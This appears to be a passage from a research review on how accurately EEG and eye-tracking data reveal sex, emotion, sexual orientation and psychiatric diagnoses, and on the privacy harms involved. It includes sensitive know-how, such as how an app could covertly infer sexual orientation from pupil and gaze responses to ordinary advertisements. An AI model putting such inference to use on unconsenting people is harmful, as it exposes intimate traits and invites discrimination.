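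A small network with a design published in 2017 and no pretraining had set the previous best score, 0.910. Segal and colleagues call the result a tie. Their model scored 0.911 with 30-second windows and 0.913 with the benchmark's usual two-second windows, another sign that longer stretches of EEG add little. Banville and colleagues consider sex classification close to saturation, meaning that the leading models are near the highest score anyone is likely to reach on this dataset.

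These are the strongest subject-disjoint results, and they show that about 80% is not a general limit. They are less informative about adults wearing other devices. The test participants came from the same project as the training participants and wore the same kind of electrode net. Boys and girls who join a mental-health project may differ in their diagnoses or in how still they sit, and a model could use either difference to infer sex. Head circumference and hair type could also help, because they affect signal quality and differ between the sexes on average. Segal and colleagues corrected for both in a separate analysis of brain age, but they do not report testing whether either helped the model infer sex.

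Segal and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on combined recordings from their company and the Healthy Brain Network, again with nobody in both the training and test data. It scored 0.891 for predicting sex. The combined group included adults up to age 81, but half the people were about 14 or younger, and the paper does not report a separate score for adults.

### Why some scores are much lower

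In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found sex much harder to infer. They used MPI-LEMON, a dataset of 64-channel EEG recordings from 203 young and older adults. Each run used about 160 people for training, 20 for choosing the model and 20 for testing, and the published scores are averages of three runs.

In their main test, Lu and colleagues left each foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings. Eight models had balanced accuracies between 0.532 and 0.644. When they retrained entire models, the best reached 0.692 and another 0.682, but several remained below 0.6. EEGNet, a small network without pretraining, scored 0.513. With only 20 test participants, one person accounts for about five percentage points, so the order of the models means little. But the gap between these scores and 0.91 is too large to attribute to the small test group.

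The results discussed so far line up by the number of people available for training:

| Study | People available for training | EEG channels | Participants | Accuracy on unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bučková and colleagues | 79 | 19 | Adults with depression | 61–67% |
| Lu and colleagues | About 160 | 64 | Young and older adults | 53–64%; up to 69% with full retraining |
| Van Putten and colleagues | 1,000 | 24 | Healthy adults | 81% |
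| Jochmann and colleagues | 1,140 | 21 | Hospital patients | 78–81% |
| Segal and colleagues | Fewer than 2,858 | About 128 | Mostly children and adolescents | 91% |

All of these are balanced accuracies or come from groups with nearly equal numbers of women and men.

The number of people in the training data most plausibly explains the pattern. A model trained on only a hundred or so people has difficulty distinguishing traits typical of women in general from traits typical of the women in its sample. A more sophisticated design seems to matter much less. A network with 6,400 parameters matched one with nine million, and the 2017 design matched a new foundation model.

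The number of electrodes cannot explain the whole gap either, since the MPI-LEMON recordings had more channels than the hospital recordings but gave lower scores. The use of unchanged foundation models also doesn't explain it all, because Segal and colleagues reached 0.891 with one, although theirs had been pretrained on recordings from the same two sources. Lu and colleagues also used one-second samples, with at most 40 from each person. Judging by the hospital data, combining each person's samples might have added a few points.

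None of these papers varied the number of people while keeping everything else the same. The largest group was also the youngest and had the most electrodes, so its ten-point lead over the adult studies could be due to its size, age or electrode count. Researchers could test the effects of size and electrode count directly by training the same network on 150, 500 and 1,000 participants from Banville and colleagues' dataset, and then with fewer channels.

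For anyone who wants to use such a model, a more important gap is that each team trained and tested within one collection of recordings. Van Putten and colleagues drew on six laboratories, but all used identical equipment. Bučková and colleagues tested for a beta difference between the sexes but did not run the original network. If someone trained a model on public hospital data and applied it to recordings from a different headset, the electrode positions, sources of noise and population would all be different. The published scores do not show how accurate the model would then be.

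### Fewer electrodes and consumer headsets

Laboratory data give some indication of how accuracy changes with fewer electrodes. When van Putten and colleagues used only the ten channels over one side of the head, accuracy fell from 81% to 76% for the left side and 75% for the right. Jochmann and colleagues added electrodes one at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy the most, and passed 70% with six. The best single channels were at the front of the head, which is promising for inferring sex with a forehead band.

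However, the six electrodes were spread from the forehead to the back of the head, an area no headband covers. If sex shows mainly in how voltage varies across the scalp, a four-channel device records that pattern very coarsely, and a one-channel device can't record it at all. Choosing electrodes by their accuracy also makes the result look better than it would with a fixed set, particularly if the same patients were used for both choosing and testing.

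Lu and colleagues ran a harsher test, blanking out randomly chosen channels in each sample. With 60% or 80% of the channels missing, most models fell to near chance on most of the tasks tested this way. This measures how well models cope with faulty sensors. A model trained from the start on a particular headband's four channels would always receive data from the same electrode positions and could perform better.

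The largest body of consumer data comes from the four-channel Muse headband. In *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood*, Hashemi, Pino and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings that 6,029 users (4,379 men and 1,650 women) had made on their own outside a laboratory. Some members of the team worked for InteraXon, which makes the headband. Users closed their eyes, spent a minute thinking of examples of given categories, and then meditated.

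Women had higher average power in most bands, especially in the beta band at the forehead. At the left forehead electrode, a typical 42-year-old woman had about 1.8 times the beta power of a typical man of the same age. Behind the ears, the difference was only around 15% to 20%. Hashemi and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including differences in the thickness of the skull and cortex. Their results show that a cheap headband can detect average differences between the sexes, even in uncontrolled conditions.

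They did not try to infer anyone's sex, and some of the statistically significant differences were tiny. During the category task, for example, total power differed significantly between the sexes at all four electrodes, and the smallest t-statistic was about 5.1. For groups of this size, that corresponds to a gap of only d = 0.15, which would give an accuracy of 53%. The difference in forehead beta was larger, but how well it predicts sex depends on how much individuals vary. To reach 81% accuracy from this measurement alone, about two thirds of women would need to be within a factor of 1.4 of the female average, and likewise for men. Forehead readings are unlikely to vary so little, because muscle activity there adds to the beta band. Combining several measurements could be more accurate, but they did not test this.

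Hashemi and colleagues discarded 47% of the sessions because noise contaminated too much of the signal. Losing that share would not greatly hinder a company with many sessions from each user, but someone with a single recording might have no usable data.

The sex ratio also matters. Only 27% of these users were women. If a model correctly classified 81% of women and 81% of men in a group like this, matching the 2018 laboratory result, only 62% of the people it labelled female would be women, because it would also mislabel many of the men. At 91% accuracy, the share would rise to 79%.

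The closest thing to a direct test on a consumer device was Dreem's competition *Predict sex from brain rhythms* (2020), on a site run by the École normale supérieure in Paris. It invited entrants to repeat the 2018 study with data from the company's sleep headband. Each example consisted of 40 two-second segments of sleep EEG from seven channels. Dreem argued that more people would make up for fewer channels, and that neighbouring channels carry much the same information. The small loss of accuracy from using only one side of the head lends this some support.

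The public description of the competition names the winners but omits their scores, the sex ratio and the number of people. It also does not specify whether the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. This last omission is serious because the company had a million full-night recordings, some users had probably contributed more than one, and a winning model might have recognised people it had been trained on. The competition shows that a company considered the task feasible with its headband, but it provides no usable measure of accuracy.

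Other sleep research does not fill the gap. *SleepXA* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) infers sex from overnight recordings and, wherever the data identify people, keeps each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Its model combines EEG with signals from the heart, breathing and other sources, all recorded in clinical sleep studies. Its results therefore do not show how well EEG alone reveals sex, let alone EEG from the one or two channels of a simple sleep band. BrainPhone used a consumer headset, but its model was trained on recordings from everyone in the test, so it does not show how well EEG reveals the sex of unseen people.

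There appears to be no adequate published test of how well recordings from a Muse, a Dreem headband or a single-channel device reveal the sex of someone new. Such a test would need hundreds of wearers for training, a separate group for testing, and a score that accounts for the sex ratio. InteraXon could have run one by 2016, when it held recordings from tens of thousands of consenting users, many of whom had given their sex.

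## How well eye movements reveal sex

In published tests, eye movements have revealed sex less accurately than laboratory EEG has. The best-documented result is 65% accuracy on people whose data had not been used to train the model, recorded with a laboratory eye tracker as they looked at images of faces. Tests with virtual-reality headsets are closer to consumer use, but the two described below had only 20 participants each.

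### How the eyes move and what they look at

Models that infer sex from gaze data usually rely on the length of fixations and the size and speed of saccades, and sometimes on pupil size. If the software has a record of what was on the screen, it can also count how often the person looked at an eye, a mouth or a window.

All these measurements depend on what the person sees. Reading produces short, regular saccades along each line, while looking at a landscape tends to produce longer ones. Pupils respond to emotional or sexual content as well as to brightness. A difference between women and men in one setting may therefore disappear in another.

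What people look at can also change how their eyes move. In *Eye Movements to Natural Images as a Function of Sex and Personality*, participants rated 80 images. Both sexes looked mostly at people, especially their eyes, but women looked elsewhere more often. Men's eye movements were 4% shorter and 4% more frequent. This could reflect a difference in how the eyes work, or it could arise because women looked away from faces to the rest of the picture more often, which takes longer movements. Asking everyone to follow the same moving dot would largely remove this ambiguity.

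Even for faces, the findings conflict. A review, *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?*, describes a video study in which men were less likely than women to look at the eyes and more likely to look at the mouth. In immersive virtual reality, *An exploratory study of the effect of age and gender* found the opposite for the eyes. When participants correctly identified a face's emotion, men had spent 27% of their viewing time on its eyes and women 23%. Mood may also matter. *Camera-based implicit mind reading by capturing higher-order semantic dynamics of human gaze* (2025) describes men looking first at a room's artwork when in a positive mood and at its windows and doors when in a negative one.

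Many of these differences are also small. In *Visual Attention to Emotional Faces in Children*, girls and boys distributed their fixations differently across the face (p < 0.001), but this explained only about 1.7% of the variation left after accounting for other effects. In *Visual attention in mixed-gender groups*, 76 people viewed pictures of women and men. At first, both sexes looked more at the pictures of women, with no significant difference between female and male observers. Towards the end of each trial, female observers looked at the pictures of men more than male observers did, with average scores of 111.1 and 107.6 and standard deviations of about 7. This gap of about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.5) is enough to infer an observer's sex with about 60% accuracy.

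### 370 people looking at faces

*Predicting Gender via Eye Movements* (Haria, Al Zaidawi and Maneth, 2022) used recordings of 185 women and 185 men from the Science Museum in London. Each participant sat in front of a monitor and looked at one of eight actors, who gazed back for between 0.1 and 10 seconds at a time. A laboratory tracker recorded their eyes 250 times a second, and the analysis used two minutes of data from each participant.

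Haria and colleagues trained their model on a random 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this with 50 random splits. Mean accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the standard deviation across splits was about four percentage points.

More splits make the average more precise, but they do not add people. If the 370 participants were a random sample of the population, the 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points either way:

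1.96 × √(0.652 × 0.348 / 370) ≈ 0.049

The 65.2% may also be slightly too high. The model combined one classifier for fixations with another for saccades, and Haria and colleagues do not mention using a separate group of people to choose their weights. With equal weights, accuracy was 63.7%.

The model used two measurements. One was the eye's highest speed during fixations, when it still drifts slightly. The other was its highest speed during saccades, divided by their duration. Using eight measurements lowered the equal-weight model's accuracy to 59.3%. The two measurements describe eye movement, but they could also reflect how steadily the tracker followed the eye, which glasses or make-up might affect.

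Women and men also differed in where on the face they looked, which neither measurement records. Women looked more at the left eye of the face (averaging 89.5 on the paper's scale, against 65.7 for the right eye), and men looked more at the right (96.2, against 66.4 for the left). The margins for the left-eye averages are about 5 and are probably standard errors, because standard deviations that small would mean this bias alone could identify sex almost perfectly. If they are standard errors, the gap between women and men is only d ≈ 0.3, and looks at the left eye would identify sex with about 56% accuracy.

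The actor's sex may also matter. According to *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?*, an earlier analysis of 405 people found the strongest left-side bias in women looking at women. A model trained on one set of faces might therefore do worse on another.

### Why small studies can score higher

When Haria and colleagues ran their method on only 45 people, with five random splits, accuracy rose to 77.5%, 12 percentage points higher than with the full group. There was still no one in both the training and test sets, but each test set had only about nine people. Adjusting the weights of the two classifiers accounted for five of the 12 points, or about two more correct answers across all five tests.

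Sargezeh, Tavakoli and Daliri (2019) reported 70% accuracy for people looking at pictures of indoor scenes, but accuracy varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Haria and colleagues chose 45 people from the face dataset to match this study and applied its six measurements to them. The best accuracy was 55%. The measurements may work better for pictures of rooms than for faces, or the original result may have been due to chance.

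Haria and colleagues cite two earlier studies that predicted sex with 64% accuracy, one of 52 people looking at natural images and one of children reading. They do not describe how either study separated training and test participants, so these figures are weaker evidence than Haria and colleagues' own about how well sex can be predicted for people who were not in the training data.

### Twenty people reading in virtual reality

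*Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues, 2019) tested a setting closer to consumer use. Ten women and ten men wore an Oculus DK2 headset with an added eye tracker and read a comic, an online newspaper and a textbook for about ten minutes each. The model inferred sex from 52 measurements of fixations, saccades, blinks and pupil size. Steil and colleagues used leave-one-out testing, so the training data never included the person being tested.

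Steil and colleagues show the accuracy of inferring sex from unprotected data only in a graph, without stating the number. It was above chance, which they put at 54%, and fell close to chance once they added enough noise for differential privacy.

Whatever the exact figure, a test on 20 people cannot be precise. Suppose a model infers sex correctly for 14 of them, or 70%. The Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula in small samples, gives this 95% confidence interval:

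(0.70 + 0.096 ± 1.96 × √(0.0105 + 0.0024)) / 1.192 ≈ 0.67 ± 0.19

The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Even 15 correct answers would give an interval starting at 53%, just below the stated chance level. The model would need at least 16 correct answers to rule out chance by this standard, which would give an interval of 58% to 92%.

As with EEG, taking more segments from each person does not make up for having few people. Steil and colleagues got about 3,600 overlapping 30-second windows per person from half an hour of reading, but they recorded only 20 people.

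Leaving out one person at a time can also bias accuracy downwards. When one of ten women is left out, nine women and ten men remain, so a model with no useful information may misclassify her as male. It may likewise misclassify each left-out man as female. This may help to explain some very low scores in *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (2022), where accuracy on noise-protected versions of this dataset ranged from 27% to 54%.

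### Consumer apps and other sensors

For *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) recorded nine women and eleven men using ten popular apps, including VRChat and Beat Saber, on a Meta Quest Pro. They trained separate models on gaze, facial expressions, hand joints, and the motion of the headset and controllers. No participant appeared in both the training and test data.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. They are not directly comparable with accuracies. In this group, always answering "male" would give an F1 of 71% if men were the target class, but 35% if the score were averaged over both classes.

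| Data | Lowest F1 for sex | Highest F1 for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 55% (office and board games) | 66% (rhythm game) |
| Facial expressions | 65% (gorilla game) | 78% (flight simulators) |
| Hand joints | 61% (shooting game) | 87% (gorilla game) |
| Headset and controllers | 65% (flight simulators) | 94% (rhythm game) |
| Headset, controllers and face | 75% (flight simulators) | 91% (shooting game) |
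| Headset, controllers, face and gaze | 75% (flight simulators) | 91% (shooting game) |

The exact scores are unreliable with only 20 people, but gaze was the weakest source overall. Adding it to the headset, controller and face data changed the score for sex by between −1 and +4 percentage points, depending on the type of app. The gaze data even included the position of each eye, so the model could in principle have used the distance between the pupils, which tends to be larger in men.

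The test may understate what gaze can reveal, because Jarin and colleagues judged each second of data separately, and one second contains only a few fixations. Combining a longer stretch of data from each person, such as the two minutes that Haria and colleagues used, might have revealed more.

The headset and controller data mainly revealed body size. The headset's maximum height was among the most useful measurements in several types of app, and performance was lower in flight simulators, where users sit down. Women and men differ in height by roughly two standard deviations, so height alone would give about 84% accuracy. Headset data could therefore reveal sex about as well as EEG did in the adult studies, and virtual reality needs that data to work.

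Gaze permissions give limited protection. Apps on Meta's headsets need the wearer's permission to read gaze, facial-expression or hand-joint data, but refusing does not hide the wearer's height from an app that tracks the headset. Jarin and colleagues found no equivalent permissions for sensor data on SteamVR, a large platform for PC virtual-reality games. Maynard, Amjad and colleagues explain in *EyeSpy* (2026) that Samsung's Galaxy XR lets apps request either coarse or fine gaze data. They also found that gaze can leak even when a headset denies apps direct access to it.

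### Larger headset datasets

Researchers have recorded enough headset users for a much better test of how well eye movements reveal sex. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of privacy and motion data in virtual and mixed reality, identifies 62 papers on extracting private information from such data. Of these, 28 used eye movements. Only eight of the 62 tried to infer demographic characteristics such as sex or age from any kind of motion, while 49 tried to recognise individuals.

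GazeBaseVR is one suitable dataset for testing how well eye movements reveal sex. It has recordings from 407 people, including 216 women and 188 men, who wore an HTC Vive Pro headset while following a dot, watching a video, reading and doing two other tasks. A model that could predict sex from the dot task would be using how the eyes move, because everyone had to look at the same target. If it worked only on the video task, it would more likely depend on where in the scene people chose to look.

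No one appears to have published a test of sex inference on this dataset. Zafar, Locke and Chaudhry (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Visual Fatigue Detection Using Eye Gaze Patterns in VR*, used it to detect tiredness, training and testing their models on different people. On the video task, one model was 54% accurate with five-second segments and 91% accurate with ten-second segments, which shows why reporting only the best of many models can mislead.

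The GazePro dataset, described in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (2024), is far larger. Of its 9,202 people, 5,376 reported being female, 3,673 male and 153 neither. The paper used it to test whether gaze could confirm a user's identity, not to infer sex. The training set alone has 6,747 people, more than twice as many as the largest EEG dataset discussed above. But GazePro is internal, so outside researchers cannot simply download it to test how well gaze reveals sex.

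Laboratory results may also be hard to apply to headsets because of differences in sampling rate. A 40-millisecond saccade gives about ten samples at the 250 per second used by Haria and colleagues, but only about three at GazePro's 72 per second. Their saccade measurement depends on the eye's highest speed, which is hard to capture with so few samples. Ordinary headset users also move their heads and choose their own content. An accuracy of 65% for seated people looking at faces is therefore a poor guide to accuracy during a game.

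### Webcams and phones

Ordinary cameras make the timing problem worse because, at 30 frames a second, they would capture the same saccade in only one or two frames. A webcam could still record which part of a page someone looks at. Differences in interests might reveal sex better than eye speed does, though that would depend heavily on the page.

The camera usually reveals sex more directly than eye movements do, because it films the face. GazeCapture and Gaze360, two image datasets used to train gaze trackers, had no sex labels. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) added them by running a face-analysis model on pictures of the participants and having a person check the results. This required no eye-movement data. The labels describe how participants looked to the model and the person checking, so they may differ from the participants' own gender.

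Gaze-based inference would matter more if the phone or browser processed the video itself and passed an app only gaze coordinates, because the app could not then infer sex from the face. None of the studies discussed here measured how accurately a model can infer sex from such webcam or phone coordinates for people outside its training data.

### Gaze compared with EEG

The gap in accuracy between gaze and EEG may be smaller than it appears, because the most accurate EEG models were trained on more people. EEG models reached 81% after training on about 1,000 people and 91% with a larger dataset, whereas Haria and colleagues used gaze data from 296 people. EEG models trained on about 160 people or fewer scored between 51% and 69%, a range that includes the 65% for gaze. A larger gaze dataset might allow a more complex model to do better, but there is no published evidence of this yet.

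Inferring sex from EEG probably depends less on what the person is viewing than inferring it from gaze does. If skull shape and other anatomy explain much of the EEG result, the signal is present whatever the wearer is doing. With gaze, an app developer needs content that women and men view differently. This makes it harder to infer sex from whatever recording is available, but the developer has some control over what users see. For example, a game could show every player the same faces and record where they look.

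Gaze tracking can also reach more people than EEG. Recording EEG requires electrodes on the head, whereas an eye tracker can be built into a gaming headset, and a phone or laptop camera can track gaze less precisely. *Gender and Emotion Recognition from Implicit User Behavior Signals* (2020) used a 14-channel Emotiv headset and a separate Eyetribe tracker to collect both signals from people looking at emotional faces, with the aim of inferring the viewers' gender. But the devices that make gaze easiest to collect often also record the user's face or the headset's height, and either is likely to reveal sex more reliably than eye movements.

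## Emotion-linked signals and what they add

EEG headsets and eye trackers can also record how someone reacts to a film, an advertisement or a face. There are three separate claims about what these reactions reveal. The first is that a device can use them to estimate the wearer's emotional state. The second is that emotional content makes sex easier to infer, because women and men react differently on average. The third is that reactions to particular content can reveal other attributes, such as sexual orientation or a psychiatric diagnosis.

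### How researchers label emotion

Most EEG emotion datasets come from people watching film clips. For SEED, one of the most widely used, 15 people wore 62-channel caps and watched 15 clips in each of three sessions. The researchers chose the clips to evoke positive, neutral or negative emotions. *Beyond Modeling Order* (2026) also describes FACED, a larger dataset in which 123 people watched 28 clips covering nine categories, from anger to tenderness.

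Viewers often rate their own feelings too. Al-Qazzaz, Sabir and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity and Entropy Analysis to Improve Gender Identification from Emotional-Based EEGs*, asked ten students to rate the strength of their reaction to each clip from 1 to 5. SEED, however, assigns labels by clip, so the correct output for anyone watching a clip from the negative group is "negative", whatever that person felt.

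Everyone watched clips from all three groups, so identifying the viewer does not help with this task. Subject leakage is therefore less of a problem than it is when inferring sex, and the greater risk is that a model identifies the clip.

### Accuracy on new people

In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including 12 EEG foundation models, on SEED. In the subject-disjoint test, they trained each model on 14 people and tested it on the fifteenth. Balanced accuracy ranged from 36.7% to 53.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among three classes.

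The models were also trained on one clip from each of the three classes for a single person, then tested on the rest of that person's data. The best model reached 55.9% accuracy, only slightly higher than on new people. But three clips are very little training data, so this result does not show how accurate a model could become after months of use by one wearer.

Other researchers report much higher scores on the same dataset. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports 88.7% accuracy on one session's recordings, also testing on each person in turn after training on the others. Accuracy was about the same when the model was trained on one session and tested on another with the same people. Its method was designed for emotion data, whereas Liu and colleagues chose general-purpose models and did not try to include the best specialised ones. Some of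 the 35-point gap may also come from researchers adjusting their methods to the same 15 people for years. The choice of method affected the score far more than whether the model had been trained on data from the person being tested.

### Emotion or film clip?

A sad film may be darker and slower than a comedy, with different music and less speech. EEG responds to sights and sounds, so a model could learn these differences and label a clip correctly even when the viewer was bored. With only five clips per class, some differences of this kind are almost inevitable. Testing the model on a person left out of training does not remove them, because the other 14 people watched the same clips.

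The within-person test by Liu and colleagues offers some evidence against this explanation. If the training clips did not reappear in the test data, the better models must have relied on something shared by clips with the same label, which could be an emotion but could also be a soundtrack. A more convincing test would use new clips and viewers who reacted differently to the same clip, then check whether the model's predictions matched the viewers' ratings or the clip's label.

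Psychologists also disagree about whether an emotion has a consistent physical signature. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026) cites the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that emotions depend heavily on context and that their physical signs vary from person to person. If the theory is right, a model trained on people watching an angry film scene may not recognise anger during an argument at home.

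The distinction also matters for privacy, because an app's operator already knows which clip the app played and learns nothing new from a model that only recognises the clip.

Results from cheap equipment are weaker. In *Gender and Emotion Recognition with Implicit User Signals*, Bilalpur, Kia and colleagues (2017) recorded 28 people with a 14-channel Emotiv headset and a low-cost eye tracker as they looked at faces showing six emotions. A model then used these recordings to classify each face's emotion as positive or negative. The best AUC was 0.53 for EEG, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.64 for gaze, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy. These scores concern the emotion on the face, not the viewer's own, and the researchers were not trying to make viewers feel angry or happy.

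Pupil size tends to reflect how strong a reaction is rather than whether it is pleasant, according to Attard-Johnson, Vasilev and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Sexual Interests with Pupillary Responses*. A headset might therefore detect that something on the screen affected the wearer without being able to tell delight from disgust.

Models may also misread some groups more often than others. *See the Emotion* (2026) notes that its three datasets, including SEED, consist mainly of people aged 18 to 35 and have no labels for race or culture, so researchers cannot use them to compare error rates across racial or cultural groups.

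### Does emotional content make sex easier to infer?

In the experiment by Bilalpur and colleagues, women named negative emotions faster and more accurately than men, with the largest accuracy gaps, of 13 to 14 percentage points, for anger and disgust. Women's EEG also showed stronger average responses to negative faces, whereas men's responses to positive and negative faces were similar. Women looked somewhat more at the eyes and mouth and men at the nose, but these differences were not significant.

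The team then used the recordings to infer the viewer's sex, either from all the faces together or from one emotion at a time. The AUCs were as follows:

| Signal and expression | All six emotions together | One emotion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, strong expressions | 0.71 | 0.64–0.71 |
| EEG, faint expressions | 0.60 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Gaze, strong expressions | 0.49 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Gaze, faint expressions | 0.48 | 0.54–0.63 |

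Bilalpur and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that sex is easier to infer from reactions to a specific negative emotion. For EEG responses to strong expressions, no single emotion did better than all six together, and happy faces worked about as well as angry ones. Separating the emotions helped with gaze, but the best score, 0.63, corresponds to only about 59% accuracy. Participants never saw a neutral face, so the experiment cannot show whether emotional content works better than unemotional content.

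It is also doubtful that the model was tested on people it had not seen in training. The team divided the data into ten parts but did not specify whether each person's trials stayed together. If the trials had stayed together, each part would have contained only two or three people and the results would probably have varied widely between runs, but the reported variation for the best EEG score was only 0.002. The model may therefore have scored higher partly by recognising individuals.

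Al-Qazzaz and colleagues reported 100% accuracy in classifying sex, using an Emotiv headset and clips meant to evoke anger, happiness, sadness or no particular emotion. They recorded six men and four women and took three ten-second segments from each clip. They too used a ten-part split and do not mention keeping each person's segments in a single part, so subject leakage may explain the score. Even if the test had kept people separate, classifying all ten correctly would be compatible with a true accuracy of 72%.

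Their data also give little reason to think that emotion was necessary. One of their two measurements, the Hurst exponent, describes how far a signal's past behaviour persists. It was lower in women for all four clips, including the neutral one.

A picture's content can still affect gaze. In *Eye Movements to Natural Images as a Function of Sex and Personality*, the 64% accuracy mentioned earlier for natural images required only fixations on a single image from an action or romance film. But action and romance films differ in many ways besides the emotions they evoke.

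In the eye-movement study that cites the theory of constructed emotion, emotion models trained and tested separately on women and on men differed only marginally in accuracy. The method therefore worked about equally well for both sexes, but their eye movements may still have differed, because each model could have learned a different pattern.

There is evidence that the sexes differ on average in how they process emotional faces, but not that showing emotional content to headset wearers makes it easier to infer their sex when their data was not used to train the model. The EEG models that did best on new people did not rely on emotional content. To show that it helps, researchers would need to record the same people with emotional and neutral material, train a model on each set of recordings, and test both models on new people.

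### Sexual orientation

Sexual interest can also widen the pupils. *Pupillary Response as an Age-Specific Measure of Sexual Interest* summarises evidence that people cannot suppress this widening at will. This makes it attractive to anyone who distrusts self-reports.

Between the 1950s and 1970s, the Canadian government tried to use pupil dilation to identify gay people, whom it considered a national risk. In *The Eyes Have It*, Rieger and Savin-Williams (2012) explain that the programme failed because its researchers measured changes in pupil size of less than a millimetre by hand, used pictures of varying brightness and struggled to recruit volunteers.

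Rieger and Savin-Williams ran a much better experiment, with 165 men and 160 women who ranged from exclusively straight to exclusively gay. Each participant sat in a dim room with their head on a rest and watched 30-second sexual videos of one man or one woman. A laboratory eye tracker measured how much wider their pupils were than when they watched landscapes. Participants then saw a man and a woman side by side, and the tracker recorded how long they looked at each.

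Both measures correlated with the sexual orientation that participants reported, but looking time did so far more strongly. A rough calculation shows what this would mean for telling exclusively straight people from exclusively gay people. In this sample, the two ends of the orientation scale are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the relationship is a straight line with an even, bell-shaped spread around it, a correlation of r gives a gap between the groups of

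d = 2.7r / √(1 − r²)

and an accuracy of Φ(d/2), as before.

| Measure | Correlation, men | Estimated accuracy, men | Correlation, women | Estimated accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil widening | 0.55 | 81% | 0.49 | 78% |
| Looking time | 0.91 | Over 99% | 0.82 | 97% |

Pupil widening alone would therefore misclassify about one person in five. Rieger and Savin-Williams stress that it did not classify everyone correctly. Including bisexual people would lower the accuracy further. Among men, strong widening to both sexes was most common in those who were bisexual, but among women it was most common in those who identified as straight. A rule learned from men would therefore label many straight women as bisexual.

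The looking-time estimates are probably too optimistic for everyday use. Participants knew the experiment was about sexual attraction. They had already rated the people in the earlier videos, and after each pair they had to say which person attracted them more, so the task of choosing may have partly determined where they looked.

The sample also had about as many exclusively gay men as exclusively straight ones, unlike the general population. Suppose 5% of an app's male users are gay and the rest are straight. If the app classifies 81% of each group correctly, only 18% of the men it labels gay will be gay. At 97% accuracy, the share would be 63%.

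Later research makes the pupil result look less dependable. Attard-Johnson and colleagues combined 19 studies and found that straight men's pupils widened more for women and gay men's more for men, but both average differences were small (d = 0.26). Straight women showed almost no difference. These values compare each group's reactions to two sets of pictures, so they do not directly show how accurately pupil responses can tell the groups apart.

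Equipment seemed to matter too. For straight men, the average difference was 0.68 in studies that used EyeLink laboratory trackers and 0.11 in those that used SMI trackers. The pictures also varied between these studies, so the trackers may not be the whole explanation. Some studies that found unfavourable results for straight men appeared to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the overall difference from 0.26 to about 0.17.

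### Why choosing the content matters

Pupils widen with sexual interest, but also in a darker room or during mental effort, so the cause cannot be identified from pupil data alone. An app that also controls the pictures can reduce this ambiguity by showing a man and a woman at similar brightness, swapping their positions, repeating the comparison and measuring each wearer against their own baseline.

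The baseline matters because pupil size varies so much between people. *Facial Attractiveness of Chinese College Students With Different Sexual Orientation* compared the average pupil size of gay and straight women and men as they looked at faces, and found no significant difference. Pupil size varied much more within each group than between the group averages.

Repeating the measurement helps only up to a point. In Rieger and Savin-Williams's experiment, each person's pupils responded consistently to different videos of the same type (reliability was at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect), so more videos would have added little. Most of the remaining error came from real differences between people with the same orientation.

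An app would not need explicit material to infer sexual orientation from pupil responses. Attard-Johnson and Bindemann (2017), in *Sex-specific but not sexually explicit*, found that straight people's pupils responded similarly to naked and dressed people of the opposite sex, so an app might be able to use clothing advertisements without arousing suspicion. Similarly, Bilalpur and colleagues propose that shopping sites infer a customer's gender from EEG responses to the faces on their pages and use it to recommend products.

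How people look at carefully chosen pictures can also reveal information about a psychiatric diagnosis. Popovic, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learning classification of documented pedophilic sexual interest from eye-tracking patterns*, studied 124 men, 34 of whom had a diagnosis of paedophilia. Their model used gaze during two picture tasks and reached a balanced accuracy of 88%. A version that used only nine measurements did almost as well.

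Errors would have severe consequences outside the clinic. If one man in 100 had the diagnosis and the model remained equally accurate, about 93% of the men it flagged would not have it. The result also depends on tasks designed around one particular interest, so it doesn't show how well gaze would reveal depression or another mood disorder.

For consumer devices, the claim about chosen content has the best support, provided the app measures where people look and for how long. Recording which of two people someone watches for several seconds does not require detecting fast saccades or tiny changes in the pupil. A headset sampling 72 times a second is fast enough, and a webcam might be. But this has not yet been shown with ordinary users who do not know what the app is testing, and the app would need access to gaze data, which some headsets do not provide. A shop or video service may learn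 much the same from what its customers click on and watch, without tracking their eyes.

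## When an inferred attribute causes harm

A company that infers a wearer's sex does not necessarily harm the wearer. The argument that it does rests on three assumptions: the company did not already know the wearer's sex, the recording reveals it, and the company, or a model it runs, acts on the result in a way that leaves the wearer worse off or otherwise wronged. Models can infer sex from laboratory EEG, and in the larger studies they were about 80% to 91% accurate on people they were not trained on. Whether the other two assumptions are true depends on who has the recording and what they do with it.

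### What a recording adds to a name

Most companies have easier ways to learn a customer's sex. A registration form may ask for it, and a name, voice or profile photograph usually reveals it. Herbert, Ramos Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring individual biases in BCI research and users*, looked up the first names of 4,678 authors in an online database that links names to genders. For 3,754 of them (80%), the database returned a gender with a stated accuracy of at least 80%.

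Someone who already has such a clue gains little from EEG. Suppose a customer's name indicates the right sex 98% of the time and an EEG model is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the probability that the name is right is

(0.98 × 0.10) / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 0.84

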